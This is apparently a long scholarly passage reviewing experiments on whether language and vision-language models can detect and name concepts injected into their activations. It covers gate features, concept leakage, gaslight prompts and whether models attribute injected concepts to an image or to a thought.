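In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B, the model that described pizzas beside the zebra, detects injected thoughts. They gave it only text, including Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They used a transcoder, which is trained separately to approximate the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. The transcoder breaks that part's work into features, which often respond to a recognisable kind of content.

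They found two groups of features. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, so the model denies an injection by default. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" sit in earlier layers, soon after the injection at layer 37, and each responds weakly to injections in particular directions. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and similar turns of phrase. Together the carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

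Macar and colleagues tested this by overwriting the gates. When they injected concepts but reset the main gates to their values from runs without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported detections in up to 25.1% of cases.

Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms. The researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it complete the description. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. If Claude is built in a similar way, this could explain the ocean answer, because the concept could affect the wording while the gates separately kept the denial in place.

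A simple bias towards answering "yes" does not explain the detections. If a vector worked by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite vector should push it towards "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection.

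The ability seems to come from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before Gemma had any training as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, training on example answers alone did not bring false alarms close to zero. They fell that far only after the model had learned from the pairs. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse made detection considerably more common, with a smaller rise in false alarms.

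### Why the prompt matters so much

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why access appears under some prompts and disappears under others. Accurate information can't fully explain the difference, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results by asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" than by describing the injection correctly. Across trials with and without an injection, accuracy with the vague question ranged from 68% to 84%, and was highest when the prompt included a page of meaningless filler text. Accuracy with the correct description was 50% alone and 70% with the explanatory document. With the same document, a false description saying that the researchers had retrained the model raised accuracy to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

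Some of these scores may not reflect access. The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer the vague question correctly just because the concept had become more prominent, without detecting anything about its own state. Other models are also less sensitive to wording. Macar and colleagues found moderate detection and no false alarms under several versions of the prompt in both Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B. A rigid yes-or-no format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

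Models may have access to their internal states but fail to report them. The late drop in Qwen's signal and Gemma's default "No" suggest this, and some prompts may avoid triggering a trained denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also suggest that AI claims of introspection are rare in training text, or that models answer such an unfamiliar question cautiously. They tested none of these explanations. The first could also make the view untestable, because defenders could attribute any failure to suppression. To avoid that, researchers need to measure the internal signal in trials where the model denies an injection, since a missing signal would mean the model had nothing to report.

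Alternatively, access may vary with the state and the question. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three smaller models at which of ten positions in a text a concept had been injected, if any. The models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing, although the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. Concepts that the models located more accurately caused only slightly larger changes in the first group's inputs, but those heads detected the changes considerably better. Two states can therefore be present at nearly the same strength while one is less available for the model to report.

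Success in that task also depended on superficial details. When the ten positions were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one. The layers at which models can detect injections also vary. The models in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) identified which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, but only when the injection was in an early layer. Claude's detections peaked two-thirds of the way through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues later found a set of reportable representations within a band of intermediate layers, which may help mark the boundary of what models can access. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses this finding.

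None of these mechanisms yet explains why the model placed the pizzas in the photograph. Gemma's gates affect whether it says yes when asked about injected thoughts. When it is asked to describe a picture instead, the circuit may not influence the answer even if it registers the injection. Critics argue that such a circuit detects only that something is unusual. If the pizza report is a lapse of a real ability, such lapses should follow a pattern. In the text experiments, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". If researchers inject each concept during a picture task and ask where it came from, Gemma should call trees a thought more often than monuments.

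## The view that nothing in the model monitors the source

Sceptics doubt that any part of a model keeps track of which concepts are present or where they came from. Saying that a model misjudged where "pizza" came from, or noticed the concept but not its origin, assumes that some part does. On the sceptics' account, the injected vector makes words about pizza more likely, and the question determines what kind of sentence those words appear in. The model therefore puts pizzas beside the zebra when it has to describe a photograph, and reports a thought about pizza when it has to answer a question about injected thoughts. If the model notices anything, it notices only that something is unusual, and a strange prompt could have the same effect.

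This account assumes little, because everyone agrees that steering makes some words more likely. But it has to explain why models say "yes" when asked whether they detect an injected thought, and why they sometimes name the right concept.

### Why a model might say "yes"

Before a model answers, it scores "yes" and "no" as possible replies. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how injection changes the gap between these scores in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept at the tokens of a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 below "no". The researchers counted a detection whenever an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no". By this measure, the model's accuracy reached 97.3%, with the strongest injection at the earliest layer.

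They then made the same injections but asked questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" In the condition with 97.3% accuracy, "yes" gained 3.19 on the question about thoughts and 3.22 on the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999. The supposed detections were a general shift in how the model answered yes-or-no questions. Even the largest average shift left "no" ahead of "yes".

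Lindsey had looked for a general shift in Claude by counting "yes" answers to unrelated questions and found none, but a count can hide a change in the scores. If L is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and the model chooses only between those two words, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose L starts at −10 for the question about the flat Earth and −2 for the question about the injected thought, and an injection adds 5 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7% for the first question and from 12% to 95% for the second. Anyone counting answers would see an effect only on the second question, although L rose equally for both.

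Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, therefore compared scores in 14 open models from five families. For each model, Sridharan subtracted the change in L on factual questions from the change in L on the question about thoughts. The average difference was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the difference ranged from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion, so the average is poor evidence about any single model. Sridharan calls the results mixed.

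Sridharan suspects that injection makes models' answers less certain, which moves L towards zero from either side. To test this, Sridharan also asked questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?" In several models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, injection made "yes" less likely, which a general push towards "yes" can't explain. In some other models, it made "yes" more likely. Across individual questions, though, large gaps between the scores tended to shrink, whether they favoured "yes" or "no".

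A loss of confidence can't explain every detection. Moving L to zero raises the probability of "yes" only to one half, but Gemma detected "trees" almost every time in the experiments by Macar and colleagues.

Results from the largest open models are also hard to fit into this account. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and used the logit lens to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers. Even when the models then denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one. On simple factual questions, injection lowered the ratio. Sridharan's 14 models included a Qwen of the same size, so the studies may disagree because they used different prompts or measured at different places in the model.

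### Why it might name the right concept

After a model in Lindsey's experiment writes "Yes, the injected thought is about", the injected vector is still active and makes the concept's name likely to come next. Sridharan calls this concept leakage.

If models recognised the concept itself, they should say "yes" more readily when asked about the right one. Sridharan asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans, for example, while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions.

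Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion by looking at wrong answers. They injected 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injected thought 53.9% of the time, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of answers at any layer. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in control trials, but 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

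Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong name was also "apple", at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the concept should produce near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, both models tended to give common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept was.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. In the usual prompt, the model's prewritten first reply is "Ok." When they replaced it with the name of the concept, such as "Bread.", correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, naming fell sharply but detection did not. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is wrong and then works out or guesses what. Because they count this detection as a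 form of introspection, they support only half of the sceptical view.

The detection signal may not be very specific to injected thoughts either. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions during an injection, at a layer and strength where detection worked well. The model said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a willingness to agree with strange claims doesn't fully explain its reports. But the report of having hands was false, and the question had suggested the sensation. Some reports about pictures could also be false and suggested by the question.

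### Sensing where a disturbance is and how strong it is

A signal that something is wrong can carry more detail than "yes" or "no". Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger thought. They also swapped the strengths, so a preference for the first or second sentence could not help. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A general shift towards "yes" could not produce this result, because the answer was a sentence number. The ability disappeared when they injected the concept later in the model, where accuracy averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30.

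The first version of their paper was called *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. The revised results qualify that title, because the model could also locate the disturbed sentence among ten. But neither task tested whether the model could tell if a concept came from the text or from the researchers, which is the sense of "source" that matters in the zebra case.

Hahami and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by making an injection into one of five sentences at layer 2. They measured how much more each attention head attended to each sentence as a result. In layer 3, the increase was largest for the injected sentence in all 32 heads on every trial. The researchers conclude that the model finds disturbances with the same machinery it uses for ordinary text, without a specialised circuit for introspection. They did not include an oddly worded sentence, so their results don't show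 whether the model could tell such a sentence from one with an injection.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for an experiment to show introspection in a strong sense. The first, privileged access, requires the model's report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a related standard, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

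Some apparent successes fail the first condition. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a Llama model read sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the model, so the model could have learned the labels from the sentences without monitoring its activations. Concept injection meets the condition because nothing in the input reveals the concept.

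The second condition, second-order computation, is close to Lindsey's fourth. It requires the report to come from a representation of another representation, such as "my normal state was altered". Depending on activations isn't enough, since everything a model does depends on them. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, for example, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects.

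Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length (norm) of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If injections usually lengthen the vector, the rule will detect them reliably, and its reports will depend on the internal state. But it doesn't monitor anything in their sense. They suggest testing such a detector on unaltered long vectors and on injections that leave the length unchanged. A rule about length would do badly on the Gemma injection worked out earlier, which lengthens the stream by only about 2%, but a similar rule about unusual directions might catch it.

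### Planting a concept through the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something is unusual. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone and began the prompt with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi", followed by the usual explanation of injected thoughts.

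They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5-72B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B on 32 concepts. For the real injections, they searched for the layer and strength at which each model did best.

In the first version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Llama-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Llama's detection rate was well above Claude's, and Singh and colleagues cite this as a reason not to take such rates at face value. But both models also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. Gemma never gave a false alarm on ordinary control trials, yet it reported an injected thought in 48.5% of gaslight trials and only 10.9% of trials with real injections.

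Another possible explanation for Gemma's result is that the model reported an injection in order to follow an instruction. The gaslight text instructs it to mention the concept in every response, and the prompt asks it to name a concept only if it reports an injection.

The second version of the test largely removes this problem. It adds "prompt manipulation" as a third answer and also invites a model that gives this answer to name the concept. No model reliably distinguished the two kinds of interference. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen-2.5-72B nearly always did. The table shows Llama-70B's answers with one of the two prompts Singh and colleagues used.

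| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Planted a concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model named the prompt as the source almost as often as it reported an injected thought. Its answers depended slightly on the actual source. Among answers that reported any interference, "injected thought" made up 52% after a real injection and 38% after a planted concept. But the rates varied widely between concepts, so this difference may not mean much.

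The model also missed the planted concept more than half the time, although it could have identified every gaslight trial from the prompt alone. Some of its errors must therefore come from poor use of the prompt, perhaps because it had to give its verdict in the first token of its answer, before it could reason.

The injection layer may also have made the task harder. In the main experiment, Llama-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, close to where the vectors for the prompt's own words enter. A concept injected there may resemble a word in the prompt more than a concept injected two-thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey got the best results.

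Singh and colleagues distinguish source monitoring from second-order representation. A model could represent its own states without knowing what caused them, and it could label sources correctly by using a simple rule like the one about length. They conclude that success in Lindsey's test is not enough to establish introspection, but not that these models lack it. For someone relying on a model's description of a photograph, though, the mechanism matters less than whether the model can tell what was in its input from what was not. The gaslight trials test that ability fairly directly, and these models mostly lacked it.

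### Replies to the sceptics

A model that confuses two kinds of disturbance may still be tracking an internal state. Someone with a fever may be right that they are ill without being able to tell whether they have flu or food poisoning. The gaslight result is evidence against the claim that models recognise injections as injections, but it leaves open whether they register a change in their own processing.

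If the vector alone puts the concept's name into the answer, as concept leakage implies, the model should name the concept about as often when nobody asks about injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, when asked, named injected concepts at a rate well above this steering-only baseline. The comparison is fair only if both questions give the model a similar opportunity to name a concept, since asking about a thought can itself lead the model to name a concept.

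Another way to limit leakage is to remove the vector before the model answers, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with Qwen. The model's choices among the nine concepts still carried 0.61 bits of information about which one they had injected, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included the document about introspection. A signal that showed only that something was wrong would give zero bits, while perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.17.

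Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say its name. The traces left in the earlier text might only make the model more likely to say the name. But the document strengthened the effect, which is easier to explain if the model was using the traces to answer the question.

Evidence from inside the models also counts against the simplest form of the sceptical view. In particular, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a vector and its opposite can both trigger detection. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a self-monitoring mechanism that can be separated from ordinary processing, and they cite this work as a first step towards it. But the circuit found in Gemma might still be detecting unusual activations without representing them as the model's own.

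The widest comparison so far supports the sceptics more than their opponents. Shiller (2026) reproduced existing injection experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December by Eleos AI, a group that studies the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems. Shiller also examined how a model's answers relate to its tendency to deny having mental states because it is an AI, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", and Shiller judges that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspective access.

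Shiller does not regard the matter as settled, because concept injection requires access to a model's activations, and companies such as Anthropic do not give outsiders that access for their strongest models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection. Since open models produce similar behaviour that may not require introspection, Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different. This argument rests on Shiller's stated assumption that we should not expect current training to produce introspection. Researchers who expect introspection to emerge in more capable models will give less weight to the failures of smaller ones. Running the gaslight trials on Claude would test whether it does better.

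## Can a vision-language model tell an injected concept from an image?

The text experiments could not show how a model handles an injected concept when the concept might also have come from a picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by choosing the picture and the concept independently. They could inject "airplane" while the model processed a blank square, a picture of a laptop or a picture of an airplane, then compare what the model said it saw with what it said someone had injected.

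If models infer the source of a concept from cues, they should report the same concept as "seen" or "thought" depending on those cues. A stronger injection should pass for something seen more often, as vivid imagery did in Dijkstra and Fleming's stripes experiment. The image should also matter, since an empty one is a good reason to doubt that an object came from it.

If models instead have limited access to their own states, they should consistently report some injected concepts as thoughts and miss others however helpful the prompt is. They should also name the injected concept more often when asked about their thoughts than when asked to say any word.

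Sceptics expect that the vector only makes the model more likely to say a word, and that the layout of the answer determines where the word appears. If they are right, the model should name the concept about as often when nobody mentions thoughts, and the concept should appear in whichever part of the answer has room for it.

All three views allow the wording of the question to affect the answers, so an effect of wording can't decide between them by itself.

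### An answer in three parts

On every trial, the model received an image and a message. The message said that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and did so on some trials only. It added, "An injected thought is separate from the image you are shown." The model then had to fill in three fields:

- SEEN, for the main object in the picture (a single word, or "nothing" if there was none)
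- INJECTED, for whether the researcher had injected a thought (yes or no)
- THOUGHT, for what that thought was about (again a single word, or "none")

If the researchers inject "airplane" while the image shows a laptop, the fully correct answer is laptop, yes, airplane. Gemma-3-27B sometimes gave it.

The study had five conditions:

- No injection, with a picture of a concept or a neutral image such as a plain colour or a checkerboard. This measures false alarms.
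- A concept injected while the model writes its answer, with a plain grey image.
- The same injection with a picture of an unrelated object, which the researchers call a conflict trial.
- A concept injected at the image tokens, a test of what makes content pass for something seen.
- A random direction in place of a concept vector, at the same relative strength.

All 150 concepts were things one can picture, such as a volcano, a teapot or a hedgehog. The researchers generated an image of each, and Gemma correctly named 147 of them when no concept was injected. For each model, they used 50 concepts to find the best layer and strength and kept the other 100 to check the result, because a setting may work well on the concepts used to choose it partly by luck.

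An answer earned the main score only if INJECTED was "yes", THOUGHT matched the injected concept and SEEN did not. The researchers call this clean introspection. A plainer name is a correct thought report, since the score doesn't measure how the model arrived at the answer.

The researchers used MiniLM, a small model that compares meanings, to decide whether a word matched the injected concept. A word counted if it was closer to that concept than to any of the other 149, which a random guess would achieve 0.7% of the time. This rule accepts loose matches, such as "loyalty" for "dog", so they also reported how often the vision-language model wrote the exact word. One researcher labelled 307 answers without seeing the automatic scores, and exact matching agreed with 96.7% of those labels.

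### Gemma names about a third of the concepts

With the grey image and a concept injected at layer 37 with strength α = 0.2, Gemma said "yes" in 44.7% of trials and gave a correct thought report in 34.7%. On the 100 concepts not used to choose the setting, the rate was 33.0%. In 972 trials without an injection, Gemma reported one only three times.

Injecting random directions at the same strength never produced a "yes" in 150 trials, so Gemma was not responding to just any disturbance of that size. The concept injections also never changed a correct "no" to a "yes" on 100 factual questions. This second control could still miss a general shift towards "yes", because it only counts answers, and *Introspection or entropy?* showed that the scores behind the answers can shift without changing the count. But such a shift would not by itself enable Gemma to name the injected concept.

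The vector itself might supply the name, as sceptics suggest. To test this, the researchers made the same injections but replaced the questions about thoughts with a request for "the first single word that comes to your mind right now". Gemma then wrote the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about thoughts. Both prompts have a one-word field in which the concept could appear, so a lack of room doesn't explain the difference. Gemma also seems to have stock replies about injected thoughts, such as "apple" and "happiness", which it gave when the researchers later pushed it into false alarms. This weakens the objection that the request for any word produced fewer matches because the injection had to displace a stock reply.

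The result depends on the layer at which the concept is injected. On the 50 concepts used for the search, correct thought reports were absent at layer 21, reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37. The experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which gave the same model only text, also worked best at layer 37. This suggests that Gemma uses at least some of the same mechanisms in both tasks.

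Singh and colleagues found that Gemma mistook planted prompts for injections far more often than it reported real ones. Their detection rate may understate what Gemma can do, because they built their vectors differently and did not test layer 37. They chose layer 8 after testing layers 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 40 and 48. The false reports after planted prompts remain a problem, since they involved no injection.

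### How the other five models fail

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the main tests on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and the open models InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives percentages for the grey image, with each model at its best setting. An answer counts as "Named as thought" only if it gives the exact word and meets the other two conditions for a correct thought report.

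| Model | "Yes" after a concept | "Yes" after a random direction | Named as thought | Named when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | No comparison |

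Qwen3-VL-8B detected injections more often than Gemma did but hardly ever identified the injected concept, as one would expect from a signal that indicates only that something is wrong. In contrast, injections clearly affected the smallest Qwen's output, since it wrote the concept in a fifth of trials when asked for any word, yet it almost always denied that anyone had injected a thought.

LLaVA answered "yes" nearly as often when a random direction was injected as when a concept was. It listed the injected concept as the object in the grey image in 48.7% of trials. It did not follow the answer format when asked for any word, so its result can't be compared with the any-word baseline. With nothing injected, InternVL reported an injection for all 150 pictures of concepts but never for the grey image.

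Four of the five models therefore named the concept less often when the question was about thoughts, as a sceptic would expect if the models track nothing. Size alone may not explain why Gemma differs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, and the researchers tested it on 50 concepts, not 150.

### Stronger thoughts become sights

Even Gemma often put the concept in the wrong place. With the grey image and an injection at layer 37, Gemma put the concept in SEEN in 0% of trials at α = 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4.

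At 0.2, Gemma gave correct thought reports in 34.7% of trials and visual reports in 22.7%, so about 40% of these mentions placed the concept in the picture. The researchers chose 0.2 because it gave the most correct thought reports, so these are unlikely to have been more common at 0.4. Visual reports rose to 51% at 0.4, so their share of mentions was probably 60% or more. The rise in visual reports is therefore more than a general increase in mentions, as the inference view predicts.

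Sceptics can also explain this. SEEN is the first field, and "nothing" is the obvious entry for a grey square. Only a strong injection would displace that word, and the concept would then appear in SEEN without the model judging where it came from.

The number of affected tokens matters in a way neither account clearly predicts. The researchers also started the injection earlier, at the blank line before the questions, affecting about 60 more tokens. At the same layer and strength, correct thought reports fell slightly to 28.0%, but visual reports fell from 22.7% to 6.0%. If the model judged by the total amount of injected content, visual reports should have become more common.

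### A real object in view

When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma usually named that object correctly, but correct thought reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. "Yes" answers also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, so naming was not the only problem.

The effect also occurs with real photographs. With 108 photographs covering 36 of the concepts, correct thought reports fell from 41.7% on the grey image to 1.9%. When the image showed the injected concept, the model nearly always correctly reported seeing it, but it reported the injected thought as well in only about 1% of trials.

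The model seems to attribute everything to the picture once there is something in it, but the answer format can't confirm this. SEEN has room for only one word, so a model that took both the laptop and the injected airplane for parts of the scene would still write "laptop", and the airplane would go unrecorded. The researchers' captioning test is better suited to finding such cases because it lets the model mention several objects.

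Gemma's difficulty also depends on the injection layer, and the picture seems to interfere less at layer 33 than at layer 37. At layer 33, Gemma answered "yes" almost as often with a visible object (45.3%) as without one (48.7%). It correctly named both the object and the injected concept in 8.7% of trials, about the same as the 8.0% in which it correctly reported the injected thought with the grey image. The researchers traced the interference to information Gemma reads from the image between layers 15 and 25.

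LLaVA's correct thought reports instead rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when an object was in view. InternVL reached 44% at one setting, but that figure is nearly meaningless because the model reports an injection for every real picture. The sceptical account fits these two models well. With a grey image, the model can report the concept under SEEN, but when a real object already fills that field, the concept ends up under THOUGHT. The model appears to have told the two apart, but it may only have put the concept in the field that was left.

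### One sentence changes the source

The researchers then kept the grey image and the injection fixed and changed the prompt. The table shows the results for layer 37 and α = 0.2.

| Prompt | Correct thought reports | Concept listed as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Adds that most trials have no injection | 20.7% | 24.7% |
| Omits the sentence separating thoughts from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
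| Asks for INJECTED and THOUGHT before SEEN | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Uses an introduction adapted from Lindsey | 0.0% | 52.0% |

Removing the separating sentence had the largest effect on visual reports. The sentence states a general rule and gives no information about any particular trial, but without it Gemma reported most of the injected concepts as objects in a blank picture. The total for both kinds of report also rose from about 57% to 75%, so some of the extra visual reports must have come from trials in which Gemma had not named the concept with the sentence in place. The sentence therefore seems to have kept some concepts out of the answer altogether, as well as telling the model which field to use.

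In human source monitoring, general beliefs can legitimately influence a judgement. For example, people who know that a projector is running will judge a faint tomato differently. The effect of the sentence is consistent with this kind of inference, but equally consistent with a model that has no information about sources and follows whatever the prompt suggests.

When THOUGHT came before SEEN, Gemma answered "no" and "none" every time, and the concept still appeared as a visible object in 17.3% of trials. This is harder to explain on the simplest sceptical account, in which the concept goes into the first field that can hold a noun. On that account, the new order should have moved the concept into THOUGHT. The yes-or-no answer evidently determines whether the concept can appear as a thought.

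When the researchers made Gemma write 2, 6 or 11 tokens with the injection running before it reached the yes-or-no question, correct thought reports still stood at 0.7%, so having written too little under the injection does not seem to explain the low rate. Perhaps Gemma uses its own first line. Once it has written "SEEN: nothing", its context includes a statement that the image is empty, which makes a thought the better explanation for any active concept. This is a guess, but one could test it by supplying the line "SEEN: nothing" and then asking about the injection.

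Results at layer 33 were worse but varied less. The rate of correct thought reports was between 5.3% and 8.0% with the standard prompt, the reversed order and the statement about most trials, and fell to 1.3% with Lindsey's introduction.

### Pictures reported as thoughts

Another prompt produced the opposite error. It described the task as an experiment on self-monitoring in which researchers sometimes "artificially insert a concept" into the model's activations, and it mentioned the image "separately". With this prompt, Gemma reported an inserted thought for 93% of the concept pictures when nobody had inserted anything. Its answers were associations, such as "loyalty" for a dog. Under the standard prompt, Gemma had made this mistake once in 151 trials. InternVL made it for every concept picture under that prompt, answering "happy" for a dog and "ripe" for an apple.

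The self-monitoring prompt also increased the first kind of error. When the researchers did inject a concept, with the grey image, Gemma listed it as visible in 52.7% of trials, more than twice the standard rate. The prompt therefore made both errors more common, whereas moving a simple threshold between "seen" and "thought" should make one more common and the other rarer. This may not rule out a threshold, because the two errors concern different content, an injected noun in one case and an association in the other, and a single threshold need not govern both.

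Gemma answered "yes" to 80% of real injections, but also to nearly every ordinary picture, so a high rate of "yes" answers under this prompt is weak evidence of detection.

### Pushing the model towards "yes"

Gemma may answer "no" after an injection because it has nothing to report, or because it holds the concept but fails to report it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by adding a second vector that pushes the model towards saying it detected an injection.

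They built this vector as follows:

1. They injected 75 of the concepts in turn at layer 37, with the grey image and the standard prompt.
2. They wrote the beginning of the answer for the model, up to the point where it must say yes or no. The supplied text included "SEEN: nothing".
3. At that point, they recorded the residual stream at layer 45 and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no".
4. They split the trials into the half with the larger gap in favour of "yes" and the half with the smaller one, and averaged the recorded streams in each half.
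5. They subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction d.

All of these trials contained an injection, so the direction captures the difference between injections that Gemma tends to report and those it tends to deny, not simply whether an injection took place.

For the other 75 concepts, the researchers made the usual injection at layer 37 and then changed the stream at layer 45 while the model wrote its answer:

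h → h + β‖h‖d

β sets the strength of the push, as α does for the concept. The choice of layer fits the text experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes features that keep the answer at "No" by default, and the most influential of them is in layer 45. Replacing the output of that part of the layer with its usual value lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. The push may act on the same mechanism, though neither study shows this.

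With the order of questions reversed, Gemma had never reported an injection. With the push at β = 0.2, it did so in 80% of trials, and 38.7% of all its answers were correct thought reports, slightly more than with the best prompt. The push carries no information about which concept the researchers injected, so the concept must have been available to the model all along. The researchers call this a closed report gate, meaning that the model could have reported the concept but didn't. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar in Qwen, where a strong signal for "yes" faded in the last layers before the model answered "no".

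With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, the same push raised "yes" answers from 0% to 39%, but only 2.7% of answers were correct thought reports. In 49% of trials, the model still listed the concept as something it saw. The researchers consider this consistent with source misattribution, because making the model more likely to report an injection did not change the source to which it attributed the concept.

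Concept leakage could explain the recovery, with the vector supplying the name once the model is forced to say "yes". This fits the results under the reversed order fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a forced "yes" led to a correct thought report about half the time under one prompt and only 7% of the time under the other.

The scoring explains only part of that gap. In the adapted prompt, SEEN comes first, and a trial can't count as a correct thought report if the model has already written the concept there. This rules out only about half the trials. In the other half, correct thought reports were still rare, at roughly 5%.

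The two prompts differ in the order of the fields, the introduction and whether they include the separating sentence, and any of these could explain the difference in results. The direction also came from trials in which the model's answer already said that it saw nothing, so it may be less effective after the model has written "SEEN: pizza". Applying the push to Lindsey's introduction with the fields reversed would help to show whether the concept is fixed in the visual report or the model is only staying consistent with its first line.

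The control trials are also a reason for some caution. The push caused a false alarm on one of 12 neutral images under the reversed order, but on 83% of them under the standard prompt. The push can therefore make the model confidently report a thought when there is none, and only the correct names show that it sometimes uncovers a real one.

### How well the predictions hold up

Gemma's answers do depend on some difference between injected and pictured concepts. Under the standard prompt, it correctly reported a thought for 34.7% of injected concepts but reported an injection for fewer than 1% of pictured ones. These rates give a d′ (the measure used for the word pairs) of about 2, which a preference for one answer could not produce.

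The model may be using a crude difference, however. The injected concepts came with a blank image and the pictured ones did not, so the model could do well by checking whether the image contained anything. Gemma's success rate at layer 37 fell to 2.7% when a real object was in view, which suggests that much of its success there depends on the blank image. Its 8.7% at layer 33 can't depend on that, since an object was always present. Those few successes are better evidence than the headline figure for the idea that models, like humans in the human theory, infer a concept's source from its qualities.

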